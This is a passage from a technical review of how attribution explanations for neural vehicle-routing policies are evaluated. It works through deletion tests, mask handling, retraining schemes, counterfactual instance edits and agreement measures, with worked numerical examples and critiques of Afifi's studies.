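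The fall in log-probability between k = 1 and k = 3 seems surprising, because the three nodes deleted at k = 3 include the one deleted at k = 1. Afifi does not explain it. One possible cause is the softmax, which compares the chosen customer with the other customers. Suppose four customers have logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, and deleting a customer lowers its logit by 6.

| Deleted | Logits | Probability of the original choice | Drop in log-probability |
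|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| The chosen customer | −2, 2, 1, 0 | 0.012 | 4.2 |
| The chosen customer and its two closest rivals | −2, −4, −5, 0 | 0.12 | 2.0 |

The choice flips in both cases, but the second deletion also lowers the logits of competing customers, so the original choice regains some probability. Another possible cause is that three nodes with the same replacement values form a cluster unlike anything in the training data. An evaluator can distinguish the two causes by recording the originally chosen customer's logit as well as its probability. If only the competing logits fell, that customer's logit stays close to its value at k = 1, whereas an unfamiliar input may raise or lower it.

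### When the top node is the chosen customer

Each candidate's logit depends directly on its own embedding, so the attribution is likely to rank the chosen customer highest. If it does, the test moves or blanks the customer that the policy was about to visit. The policy then chooses a different customer, but this is very little evidence about why it chose the original one.

Afifi's figures fit this possibility. When a choice does not flip, it is still the most probable of at most 51 options, so its probability is at least 1/51 and its log-probability can have dropped by no more than ln 51 ≈ 3.9. Averaged over the six policies, the drop at k = 1 is 7.0 and the flip rate is 48%. The steps that flipped must therefore have an average drop of at least

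(7.0 − 0.52 × 3.9) / 0.48 ≈ 10.4,

which means that the probability of the original choice fell by a factor of more than 30,000. (This assumes that his log-probabilities come from the softmax the policy uses, which his inconsistent margins leave in doubt.) Such a collapse at about half the steps is what one would expect if the top node was often the chosen customer. It does not prove it, and Afifi gives no count of how often the two coincide.

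Suppose an attribution ranks the chosen customer highest at 45% of steps, and deleting that customer always changes the choice. At the other 55% of steps, deleting the top-ranked node changes the choice only 4% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.04 ≈ 47%. An attribution that never ranked the chosen customer highest, but at 47% of steps gave the top rank to a rival or neighbour whose deletion changed the choice, would have the same rate and be far more informative.

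The same problem could explain why the attribution methods are hard to tell apart. In Afifi's study, the average flip rates at k = 1 for gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are within two percentage points of each other, although the methods disagree about which constraint family matters most. If all three usually rank the chosen customer first, the test usually deletes the same node for each, so their flip rates should be similar.

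The remedy is to exclude the chosen customer from the ranking and delete the top k of the remaining nodes. The evaluator should also report how often the attribution ranked the chosen customer first.

Afifi reports no flip rate for randomly chosen nodes, so it is unclear how much of the 46 to 52% is due to the ranking. This comparison is routine in other fields. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), for example, deletes the same number of randomly chosen elements as a control. For routing, a random draw from all 50 customers would be too weak a control, because it would include the customer the policy chose only 2% of the time and would often land on customers already visited. A fairer control excludes the policy's choice and draws unvisited customers about as far from the vehicle as those the attribution selected.

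### Frozen and recomputed masks

Editing an input can change what the network computes and which choices the mask allows. These effects are easy to separate in a small constructed example, where a vehicle has 5 units of capacity left and the policy scores each customer as the negative of its distance.

| Customer | Distance | Demand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 6 | masked |
| B | 2.0 | 3 | −2.0 |
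| C | 2.2 | 1 | −2.2 |

The policy chooses B with probability 0.55. The score does not depend on demand, so the gradient with respect to each demand is zero and a gradient attribution gives demand no importance. The evaluator tests this attribution by setting all three demands to zero.

If the evaluator keeps the original mask (a frozen mask), A stays blocked, the policy chooses B again and no probability changes. If the software recomputes the mask from the edited instance, A now fits into the vehicle and has the highest score, −1.0. The policy switches to A, which has a probability of 0.60, and B's probability falls to 0.22, a log-probability drop of 0.91.

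The test with the frozen mask correctly shows that the network ignores demand, while the test with the recomputed mask correctly shows that demand affects the route, because the solver would have gone to A if A had fitted. A dispatcher who asks why the van drove past A needs to know that A did not fit, and the attribution does not include this.

Computing gradients through the mask would not help, because the mask's slope with respect to A's demand is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Lowering the demand from 6 to 5.5 leaves A masked, and lowering it to 5 unmasks A.

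Setting features to zero can also change the mask. A customer with zero demand is easier to serve, but one with a deadline of zero is impossible to serve in time. If an evaluator sets all features of the chosen customer to zero in a problem with time windows and lets the mask update, the mask will rule that customer out. The policy's choice will then flip at every step with a feasible alternative, even if the network ignores everything about that customer.

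Running the test both ways and reporting both results is safest. The two results usually agree under a recourse decoder, because it blocks only customers already visited. The evaluator must still decide whether to calculate the remaining capacity, which this decoder receives as an input, from the original or the edited demands of customers served earlier.

### The choice of replacement value

In image classification, where most of the research on deletion tests comes from, the choice of what replaces the deleted pixels can determine which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with noise, a single value such as zero or the mean, values from the surrounding area, or a version that kept part of the image's frequency content. The ranking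 of the methods changed depending on which replacement they used.

The way an evaluator changes the inputs can determine which attribution method scores better, even for a linear model whose workings nobody disputes. One example is F = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. The gradient ranks x₁ first, because 3 is larger than 1, while gradient times input ranks x₂ first, because 5 is larger than 3. Setting x₁ to zero changes F by 3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so gradient times input scores better. If the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to an input, F changes by 1.5 on average for x₁ and by 0.5 for x₂, so the gradient scores better.

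A good replacement should remove the information and still leave an input that resembles the training data. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. The ones that removed the most information also produced the images least like the training data.

Routing instances have the same problem, since zeroing a customer's coordinates moves the customer instead of removing it. Random changes are unreliable too, because they can make an instance invalid. When Afifi added random noise to instances in his May study without checking the result, 81% of the candidates had a negative demand or a time window that closed before it opened.

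With a routing policy, unlike an ordinary image classifier, a node can be removed from the input. Attention encoders accept any number of nodes, and an instance with 49 customers looks much like one with 50. Removal works for rival customers and for customers visited earlier, provided that the context still records what the vehicle has already used. The chosen customer cannot be tested this way, because the policy cannot choose a customer who is not in the input.

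For a single feature, the evaluator can average over plausible values instead of picking one. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, define the removal of a feature from a policy's input this way. If C is the set of features that remain known, the probability of action a becomes

π̃(a | C) = E[π(a | S) | S agrees with the actual state on C],

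where S ranges over the states that the policy visits. Exact matches are rare in a large problem, so they train a second network to estimate the average.

In the example above, suppose demands are whole numbers from 1 to 9, all equally likely and unrelated to position. Drawing a new demand for A and recomputing the mask makes A feasible whenever the demand is 5 or less, so the choice flips in 5/9 ≈ 56% of draws. Drawing a new demand for B makes B infeasible in 4/9 ≈ 44% of draws. With the frozen mask, both figures are zero. These percentages depend on the range of demands, but not on an arbitrary replacement value such as zero.

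### Retraining after removal

A network may change its choice on an edited input because the input is unlike anything in its training data. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to rule this out. The evaluator removes the top-ranked inputs from the training examples, trains a new network on what is left and measures how much worse it performs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), removing the inputs that a good attribution ranks highest should reduce accuracy much more than removing the same number at random.

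In the original ROAR experiments, many popular attribution methods did no better than removing inputs at random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the test is partly to blame, because the retrained network can learn from information that the original network did not use. For example, the policy described earlier always goes to the nearest customer, so a correct attribution ranks distance highest. But if near customers also tend to have early deadlines, a policy retrained without distances can learn to follow deadlines and perform almost as well, and the correct attribution then fails the test.

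They also found that removing inputs from the highest score downwards can leave useful information in the data. An input with a large negative score counts as evidence against one option, but it can still carry a lot of information about the task, and the new network can use it if it isn't removed. Ranking by absolute value avoids this, and Afifi's node scores already use absolute values. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping only the top-ranked inputs and checking how well a network can learn from them. To save time, they adjust only the original network's final layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, which is about 100 times faster than retraining in full.

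The pattern of deletions can leak information. This could be a severe problem in routing. If the top-ranked node is usually the chosen customer, a policy retrained on the edited data can learn to go to whichever customer has been blanked out. It would perform well, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the attribution had missed the important inputs. A later method, ROAD, avoids retraining and fills the gaps with estimated values to make them harder to detect. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that ROAR can rank attribution methods differently depending on whether the evaluator removes the most or the least relevant inputs first. ROAD is designed to reduce the leak that causes this inconsistency, but its results still vary with the model, the data set and the length of training.

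In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) prevent this leak by fine-tuning the network without using any attribution. They fine-tune it once, on inputs with up to a share β of their parts deleted at random. In the test, they delete a random selection of the top-ranked inputs, never more than a share β of all inputs. With 50 customers and β = 0.1, the limit is 5 deletions. To test the 10 top-ranked customers, the evaluator deletes 5 of them at random, repeats this with other random selections and averages the results. The evaluator uses the same fine-tuned network for every attribution method.

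Zheng and colleagues checked their test by adding increasing amounts of random error to an attribution method, so they knew in advance how the resulting versions should rank. Their test recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did. Plain deletion sometimes rated entirely random attributions above ones that matched the known answer.

All of these methods except ROAD test a network other than the one in use. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes that retraining does not directly assess the original explanation of a particular instance. Retraining a policy also requires attributions for every step of every training solution, which takes a lot of computation. Random fine-tuning is more practical for judging one deployed policy, provided the fine-tuned policy still makes the same choices as the original on unedited instances.

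### Sufficient subsets

Deletion tests whether the decision needs the top-ranked nodes. The converse test keeps those nodes, hides all the others and checks whether the decision survives. Afifi used a version of this in his May study on vehicle routing with time windows. He looked for the smallest set of nodes S for which

Pr[a*(x′ with only S visible) = a*(x′)] ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x′ is the instance with random noise added to its features (standard deviation 0.05), a* is the greedy choice, and hidden nodes receive a baseline value. He set ε = 0.2, so the two choices should agree at least 80% of the time. The search adds nodes in order of attribution score and estimates the agreement rate from M noisy copies after each addition. It stops when the estimate exceeds 80% or the set reaches 25 nodes.

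Hoeffding's inequality determines how many copies are needed. If p is the true agreement rate and p̂ the estimate from M independent copies, then

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Mt²).

To keep this error probability below δ, M must be at least ln(2/δ) / (2t²). With δ = 0.2 and t = 0.2, that is ln(10) / 0.08 = 28.8, or 29 copies. But the search may test up to 25 sets, and each test is another chance of error. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, so that the chance of any error among them stays below δ:

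M ≥ ln(2 × 25 / 0.2) / (2 × 0.2²) = ln(250) / 0.08 = 69.02.

Rounding up gives 70 copies.

The guarantee is weaker than the 80% target suggests, because Afifi uses ε = 0.2 both as the permitted disagreement and as the error t in the estimate. An estimate just above 80% that may be off by 20 points guarantees a true rate of only about 60%. To guarantee 80%, the evaluator could demand an estimate of 90% and reduce t to 0.1, which requires ln(250) / 0.02, or 277 copies. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time, so with δ = 0.2, errors could affect up to 13 of 64 steps on average.

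The search succeeded at 40 of the 64 steps that Afifi tested, all on one trained network. The successful sets had a mean size of 4.97 nodes, a median of 2 and a maximum of 24. The mean leaves out the 24 failures, each of which would have needed at least 26 nodes in that order. Counting them as 26 raises the mean to about 12.9.

The failures had smaller margins, with a median of 0.36 logits against 0.83 for the successes. Afifi concludes that they were near-ties that the noise could decide either way. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the agreement rate in the failed cases stayed below 20% for every set size. If noise had only made the policy pick at random between two customers, the choices would still have agreed about half the time. Either several customers were almost tied, or hiding nodes consistently pushed the policy towards a different customer.

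Finding a small set of inputs that is sufficient to preserve the policy's choice can be as trivial as flipping the choice by deleting the chosen customer. If the set contains the chosen customer and every rival has the same baseline values, the policy may pick the chosen customer simply because those values make the rivals poor options. A suitable control is to test random sets of the same size that also contain the chosen customer. If these preserve the choice as often, the rest of the ranking is no better than random selection at finding inputs that preserve it.

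### Networks with random weights

An attribution can also reflect a network's design instead of anything it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this. It compares the attributions for a trained image classifier with those computed after the trained weights are replaced with random ones, starting from the output layer. If the two sets of scores are similar, the method cannot be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients passed the test, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its scores hardly changed.

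For gradient times input and integrated gradients, randomising the weights reduced the correlation between the old and new signed scores to about zero, but the unsigned scores still resembled the originals. This is because the gradient is multiplied by the input, which stays the same. In a routing instance, a customer at coordinates (0.9, 0.9) will tend to score higher than one at (0.05, 0.05) under any weights. Node scores that sum the absolute values of gradient times input therefore have this weakness.

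Critics accept that an attribution should depend on the trained weights, but doubt that this test measures that dependence well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that similar scores for a trained and a random network can be correct. If an image contains only one digit, both networks may respond mainly to the digit. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different parts of the image, such as detecting whether the lower half of a digit is missing. Guided backpropagation also passed the test on these tasks, so the test no longer distinguished it from plain gradients.

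Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise gets almost the best possible score on the randomisation test, because two sets of random numbers are unrelated. They also show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, especially where skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test, but it clearly beat plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

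Afifi's July study uses random weights differently. It compares flip rates, whereas Adebayo and colleagues compared the attributions themselves.

| Encoder | flip@1, trained | flip@1, random weights | Δlogp@1, trained | Δlogp@1, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.47 | 0.27 | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| UniMP | 0.49 | 0.12 | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| MoE | 0.47 | 0.14 | 7.28 | −0.40 |

Afifi concludes that part of what the attribution highlights in the attention encoder comes from the encoder's architecture. The flip rates alone cannot establish this. In the untrained attention network, deleting the top node changes the choice at 27% of steps, yet the log-probability of the original choice drops by only 0.01 on average. An untrained network may give many customers nearly equal logits, so that almost any edit can change which one it chooses. The difference between the untrained networks' flip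 rates, 27% and 12%, may therefore reflect how close the top logits are in each network.

A faithful attribution can produce a high flip rate on an untrained network, because that network also computes its choices from its inputs and the attribution should find the ones that matter. Interpreting the rate again requires the flip rate for random nodes, which is missing. If deleting a random node from the untrained attention network also changes 25% of the choices, the ranking adds only two percentage points. If it changes 3%, the attribution works on the untrained network too.

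A more direct test of how much the ranking depends on training would apply the random network's ranking to the trained policy. The evaluator computes an attribution on the random network for the option the trained policy chose, then deletes the highest-ranked nodes from the trained policy's input. Deleting nodes by the trained policy's own ranking should produce clearly more flips. Both rankings must exclude the chosen customer, since it could otherwise come first in both and hide the difference.

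## Editing the instance while keeping it valid

Instead of deleting a value, an evaluator can replace it with another that it could really have had, such as a deadline of 12:00 in place of 10:00, and see whether the policy chooses differently. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* defines a counterfactual as the closest feasible input that changes a model's output. For a routing policy, the input is the instance, the output is the choice at one step, and "feasible" means that the edited instance is still a valid problem.

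### What makes an edited instance legal

Random edits often produce invalid instances. An edit might give a customer a demand of −2, so that serving it frees two units of capacity, or a time window that closes before it opens, so that no vehicle can serve it. If the policy's decision flips after such an edit, the flip may only reflect the unfamiliar input, as in a deletion test.

Most of the unchecked edits in Afifi's May study had such errors, and only 19.3% passed. A low pass rate is unsurprising when an edit changes many values at once. If each of 50 customers independently has a 3.2% chance of an illegal value, only about 20% of edits will be valid (0.968⁵⁰ ≈ 0.20).

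An edit can make an instance unsolvable even if each number is valid on its own. RL4CO, the software library used for Afifi's policies, lets a vehicle refill at the depot but not split one customer's delivery between two visits. If the capacity is 10 and an edit raises one customer's demand from 9 to 11, every number is still positive, but no legal solution exists.

### Sampling, filtering and certifying

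Afifi's May procedure handles both problems. At each step of a solution, it works as follows:

1. Pick one kind of feature, such as demand, and add bounded random noise to all its values. Successive samples take the kinds of feature in turn.
2. Discard the sample if any value is illegal. This check takes about 0.1 milliseconds.
3. Run the policy on the edited instance. If the choice changes, add up the absolute changes to the input, and keep the edit if this total is the smallest so far.
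4. After 128 samples, give the best edit to a constraint solver, a program that searches for a solution satisfying every constraint. Accept the edit if the solver finds one within the time limit.

He tested 384 steps per problem (three networks, 16 instances and eight steps of each).

| Problem | Steps with a flip | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing with time windows | 344 | 344 |
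| Orienteering | 315 | 281 |
| Flexible job-shop scheduling | 59 | 59 |

The 34 rejected orienteering edits broke the instance generator's rule that prizes must be positive. The 19.3% is not a fair baseline for these figures, because the unchecked edits changed all kinds of feature together and so had more chances to make an instance invalid.

The certificate guarantees that the edited instance satisfies the solver's model of the problem, but not that the edit is the smallest one that flips the choice. A missing certificate is weak evidence that no valid edit flips the choice, because a timeout counts as a rejection and only the smallest flipping edit is sent to the solver. A slightly larger edit might have passed at some of the 34 rejected steps.

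In Afifi's algorithm as written, the solver also receives only the edited instance, not the route built so far. Suppose a vehicle with a capacity of 10 has already served customers who want 8 units in total, and an edit raises that total to 11. The solver may still find other routes that work, but this vehicle could not have reached its present state. Editing only unvisited customers avoids this particular error.

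The high flip rate for vehicle routing is less impressive than it looks, because the search has 128 attempts. If each sample had a 1.75% chance of flipping the choice, the search would succeed at 1 − 0.9825¹²⁸ ≈ 90% of steps, which is the rate Afifi found. The resulting edits are also hard to read, since each one changes the same feature for every customer. An edit to 50 demands shows that the choice depends on demand, but not on whose. An evaluator could narrow it down by restoring the original values one customer at a time for as long as the flip persists. (Afifi mainly uses the certified edits as a reference for scoring attributions.)

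A stronger guarantee is possible for some edits. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, edited travelling salesman instances so that the new optimal tour was known without solving them again. They start from an instance with a known optimal tour and add a point Z between two neighbours P and Q on it. The new tour is optimal if the detour

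d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

is smaller than the same quantity for every other pair of points. If the tour follows the edges of a square with sides of length 1 and Z lies 0.1 outside the middle of one side, the detour through Z from that side is 0.02. The next smallest, from a diagonal, is 0.30, so Z belongs on that side.

With such edits, an evaluator can tell whether a changed choice follows a change in the best tour. The neural solvers that Geisler and colleagues tested performed poorly after small edits of this kind, so a changed choice may come from a policy's brittleness. In that case, the policy does depend on the edited input, but a dispatcher should not mistake that dependence for a sound reason for the choice.

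### Searching along the gradient

Instead of sampling at random, Afifi's July study uses the gradient of the margin to estimate how far an input has to move. The search considers seven changes, each of which loosens a constraint:

- for a customer, a later end to the time window, a shorter service time, a smaller delivery or a smaller pickup;
- for the whole instance, a larger vehicle capacity, a longer distance limit or a later closing time at the depot.

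If Δ is the margin of the chosen customer over the runner-up and x is the value to be changed, the estimated step is

δ = Δ / |∂Δ/∂x|.

The search drops a change if the gradient shows it would widen the margin, if the new value would be illegal, or if δ is more than five times the larger of |x| and 1. It then tries up to three of the smallest remaining changes, makes each one 5% larger than estimated, and reruns the policy's step.

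In an invented example, the policy chooses B over C by a margin of 1.2. For simplicity, the table covers only changes to C and to the whole instance.

| Change | Present value | ∂Δ/∂x | Estimated step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter service at C | 0.5 hours | 4.0 | −0.3 | try first |
| Later window end at C | 2 hours | −0.8 | +1.5 | try second |
| Later depot closing | 8 hours | −0.1 | +12 | try third |
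| Smaller delivery at C | 3 units | 0.3 | −4 | illegal, below zero |
| Smaller pickup at C | 0 units | 0.5 | −2.4 | illegal, below zero |
| Larger capacity | 10 units | −0.02 | +60 | too large, six times the value |
| Longer distance limit | 20 km | 0.05 | none | wrong direction |

The search cuts C's service time by 0.315 hours. Suppose the margin falls only to 0.3 because the network's response is nonlinear. The search then extends C's window by 1.575 hours, the margin becomes −0.1, and the policy switches to C. The explanation is that the policy would have gone to C if C had accepted a delivery about 95 minutes later. A slightly larger cut in service time might also have worked, but the search tries only one length for each change.

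Afifi found a successful edit at 32 to 49% of steps, depending on the policy. He notes that these rates are lower bounds, because a longer search could find more. The rates also depend on the list of changes, which doesn't include changes to coordinates. If a policy chose only by distance, the search would seldom find a successful edit, even though moving a customer would easily change the policy's choice.

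The edits may also be large. Their reported sizes range from 0.82 to 1.23 for recourse policies and from 1.03 to 1.46 for hard-mask policies. If these sizes are relative, as the search's limit is, a typical edit changes a value by about 100%.

### Making an infeasible customer feasible

The July search also records another kind of success, which Afifi calls "make-feasible", where the runner-up breaks a constraint in the original instance but satisfies it after the edit. This happened at 3 to 6% of steps for the recourse policies and at 0% for the hard-mask policies. A check with 100 customers and one seed per policy gave 3% and 0%. A make-feasible edit shows that the policy ranked an infeasible customer second and that a particular change would remove the violation, but it does not have to change the policy's choice.

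The 0% for the hard-mask policies follows from the search, which picks the runner-up only from customers that the mask permits, so the runner-up is always already feasible. The search can therefore miss useful edits. In the earlier example of frozen and recomputed masks, reducing customer A's demand from 6 to 5 would have sent the policy to A, but this search would never have picked A as the runner-up.

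Afifi therefore repeated the search on the three hard-mask policies, choosing the runner-up from all unvisited customers, as under recourse. The make-feasible rate was still 0%, because the runner-up was almost always feasible. He concludes that the difference between the decoders comes from the trained policy, not the mask.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Afifi says the search runs only when the chosen customer has a higher logit than the alternative. In the example, B has a score of −2.0 and the masked customer A has −1.0, so B's margin over A is −1.0 and the search would skip the step. The skipped steps are the ones where the mask excludes a customer that the network scored higher than the chosen one. One of his figures suggests that steps may have dropped out this way. For the policy with the UniMP encoder, the share of steps with an alternative fell from 75% to 72%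 when the pool widened, although adding candidates to the same steps cannot remove an alternative. Afifi does not explain the fall.

Even if the difference does lie in the trained networks, it could come from the recourse decoder's extra inputs, such as the remaining capacity, rather than from training with a penalty for infeasible choices. Training a hard-mask policy with the same inputs would help to separate these explanations. Counting how often a masked customer has a higher logit than the chosen one would also help.

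### Moving the later points of a route

In the travelling salesman problem, any set of distinct points is a valid instance, so an evaluator can move points freely. Askari and colleagues used this to test whether a policy's current choice depends on where it would go afterwards.

Call the policy's choice a and its second choice b₁. They forced the policy to take b₁, let it continue greedily, and recorded the next four points, b₂ to b₅. Then they returned to the original step, moved those four points and left a and b₁ where they were. To pull the route together, they moved each point part of the way towards the one before it:

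new position of bᵢ = (1 − α) · bᵢ + α · bᵢ₋₁.

If α = 0.5, b₁ is at (0.5, 0.5) and b₂ is at (0.7, 0.5), then b₂ moves to (0.6, 0.5). The comparison edits pushed the points apart, moved them in random directions, or moved a point much later in the route, such as b₁₀.

They measured how much the edit changed the logit of b₁ minus the logit of a. If the edit moves the logit of a from 5.0 to 4.8 and the logit of b₁ from 4.0 to 4.4, the difference goes from −1.0 to −0.4, a shift of 0.6 towards b₁. The policy still chooses a, but a is now 1.5 times as probable as b₁, down from 2.7 times.

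Pulling the later points together shifted LEHD's preference towards b₁, while the other edits had no meaningful effect. In POMO, this edit also had more effect than the others, but much less than in LEHD. Askari and colleagues conclude that LEHD is far more sensitive to points beyond the next one, and their steering of future-node activations supports this. Part of the difference could still come from LEHD's logits reacting more strongly to edits in general. Moving b₁ itself in both networks would provide a scale for comparing the shifts.

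The result is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Duan and colleagues, in which LEHD's preference for a city usually weakened when the city moved closer to its nearest unvisited neighbour. Moving b₂ towards b₁ also made b₁ less isolated, yet LEHD's preference for b₁ grew. However, Askari and colleagues shortened a stretch of four steps, while Duan and colleagues moved one city. One group also chose steps where the decision was close, while the other chose states where isolation seemed to matter most. Running both edits on the same steps would show whether LEHD weighs isolation against the length of the route ahead. Until then, neither result supports a general rule such as "LEHD prefers isolated cities".

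### Explaining the route instead of the policy

Some counterfactual explanations do not involve the policy. *RouteExplainer* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2024) explains the edges of a finished route, where an edge is a trip from one stop to the next. A user asks why the vehicle went from B to C and not from B to D. The method keeps the route up to B, forces the trip to D, and has a solver find the best way to finish. It then compares the two routes, for example by travel time and by how many of the remaining stops each can reach, and a language model puts the comparison into words. In one of the paper's examples, a tourist sightseeing in Kyoto considers going to a different temple next.

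The method also labels the purpose of each edge. For a route with time windows, it solves the rest of the problem again without the time windows. If the solver still takes the same edge, the label is "route length", and otherwise it is "time window". To save time, Kikuta and colleagues train a classifier to predict these labels. On problems with time windows and no prizes, it scores between 92.5% and 94.5% on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each label equal weight. This score measures how well the classifier reproduces the rule's labels, but doesn't show whether those labels match how the original solver chose its edges.

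Kikuta and colleagues designed the method to work with any solver, so a route drawn by hand would get the same explanation as an identical route from POMO. A policy that always goes to the nearest customer and one that always goes to the customer with the earliest deadline would get the same label whenever they produced the same route. A dispatcher can learn from this what effect a detour would have, but not why the policy avoided it.

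Afifi's May study describes RouteExplainer's counterfactuals as unconstrained and illegal about 81% of the time. But RouteExplainer changes an edge in the route without editing the instance, and the 81% figure comes from Afifi's own random edits.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) looks for edits to the instance that change the optimal solution. In its toy example, a planner who wants to keep traffic out of the city centre does best to waive a toll on another road, which makes the bypass more attractive. A learned policy might still send vehicles through the centre without the toll, because its choices are not always optimal.

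### What a changed choice proves

If moving P's deadline from 10:00 to 12:00 makes the policy go to Q, the choice depended on that deadline, at least in that state. Even with a frozen mask, the flip does not show how the network used the deadline. It may have ranked the customers by deadline, calculated how much time the vehicle had to spare, or combined deadline and distance into one score.

An unchanged choice is weaker evidence than a changed one. Suppose a policy goes to customer P if P is either the nearest customer or the one with the earliest deadline, and P is both. The policy still chooses P if only the deadline is made later or if P is only moved farther away. It switches to another customer only when both changes are made together, so an evaluator who tried them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither distance nor deadline mattered.

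## Comparing attribution methods with one another and with a known answer

A deletion test or a counterfactual edit checks one explanation at a time. An evaluator can also run several attribution methods on the same decision and compare their scores. This takes little effort, but the result is hard to interpret, because the methods may disagree because they measure different things, or agree because they share an error. Comparing an attribution with an answer known in advance is more informative, if that answer is right.

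### Measures of agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when they consider two explanations to disagree. Most compare the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores couldn't be compared, because each method has its own scale. Krishna and colleagues used these answers to derive six measures of disagreement.

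The simplest is top-k overlap:

overlap@k = (number of inputs in the top k of both methods) / k.

Three stricter versions count a shared input only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. The last two measures compare whole rankings. One is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. The other is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of inputs and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of input i. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

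Suppose one method ranks five customers A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Their top-2 overlap is 1 because both put A and B in the top two, but the version that requires equal ranks gives 0 because they order A and B differently. Eight of the ten pairs of customers are in the same order in both rankings, and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 · 4/120 = 0.8.

An overlap means little without the level expected by chance, which is k/n for two random rankings. With 50 customers and k = 5, that is 10%. Krishna and colleagues also set k = 5 for one of their data sets that has only seven features. Two random rankings of seven features would overlap by 71% on average, and no two rankings could overlap by less than 60%.

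Rank correlation gives every input equal weight, so it can understate or overstate how well two methods agree. If two methods rank the same five of 50 customers highest, in the same order, but rank the other 45 at random, ρ is only about 0.27. If both put the 25 customers already visited at the bottom and rank everything else at random, ρ is about 0.75. Restricting the comparison to unvisited customers avoids the second problem.

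When each method names one category, such as the dominant constraint family, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if the two sources chose independently, each naming every family as often as it does now. Suppose one method names capacity at 90% of steps and time windows at 10%, while another names them at 80% and 20%. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If the methods agree at 74% of steps, κ is 0, and if they agree at 87%, κ is 0.5. Kappa is also 0 if one method always names the same family, unless the other always names that family too, in which case κ is undefined.

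### Equal flip rates, different explanations

In Afifi's July study, gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have flip rates within two percentage points of each other but attribute the decisions to different families:

| Method | Largest share, attention encoder | Largest share, graph encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Capacity and demand, about 60% | Geometry |
| Integrated gradients | Time windows, over 40% | Geometry, over 50% |
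| DeepLIFT | State of the decoder | State of the decoder |

The decoder's state includes running quantities such as the remaining capacity. A dispatcher who asked why the attention policy chose its routes would get the answer "capacity", "time windows" or "the vehicle's current state", depending on the attribution method.

Both results can hold because they use the scores differently. The deletion test adds up each customer's scores and perturbs the whole customer. The family shares add up the scores of each feature over all customers. A small example has two customers, A and B, each with a demand of 0.2 and a deadline of 2.0, and

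F = 3 · demand(A) + deadline(A) + 0.3 · demand(B) + 0.1 · deadline(B).

| | Gradient | Integrated gradients, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of customer A | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Score of customer B | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| Share of demand | 75% | 23% |
| Share of deadlines | 25% | 77% |

Both methods rank customer A first, so the test perturbs the same customer and the flip rates are identical. But the dominant feature family is demand under the gradient and deadlines under integrated gradients. Both results are correct, because F changes more per unit of demand, while the deadlines are further from zero and so contribute more to the total.

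Afifi calls the methods equally faithful, but his test supports this only for their rankings of customers. To test a claim about families, the evaluator has to edit one family at a time, for instance by redrawing all the demands while keeping the deadlines unchanged.

All three methods attribute more to the decoder's state in recourse decoders than in hard-mask decoders. The state inputs' share of the attribution is 7 to 11 points higher under gradient and integrated gradients, and about 20 points higher under DeepLIFT. However, this share is a sum over the state inputs, and recourse decoders have more of them, so it could be higher simply because there are more inputs to add up.

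### Why methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, text and images. On tables, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Their formulas suggest this is because, with a baseline of zero, only the second pair multiply a slope by the input.

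*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar effect. It explains 103 decisions of a policy that chooses which of eight product types a German maker of household appliances makes next. It compares gradient times input with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP. SHAP gives each input its Shapley value, which is the change in the output when that input's value becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could become known.

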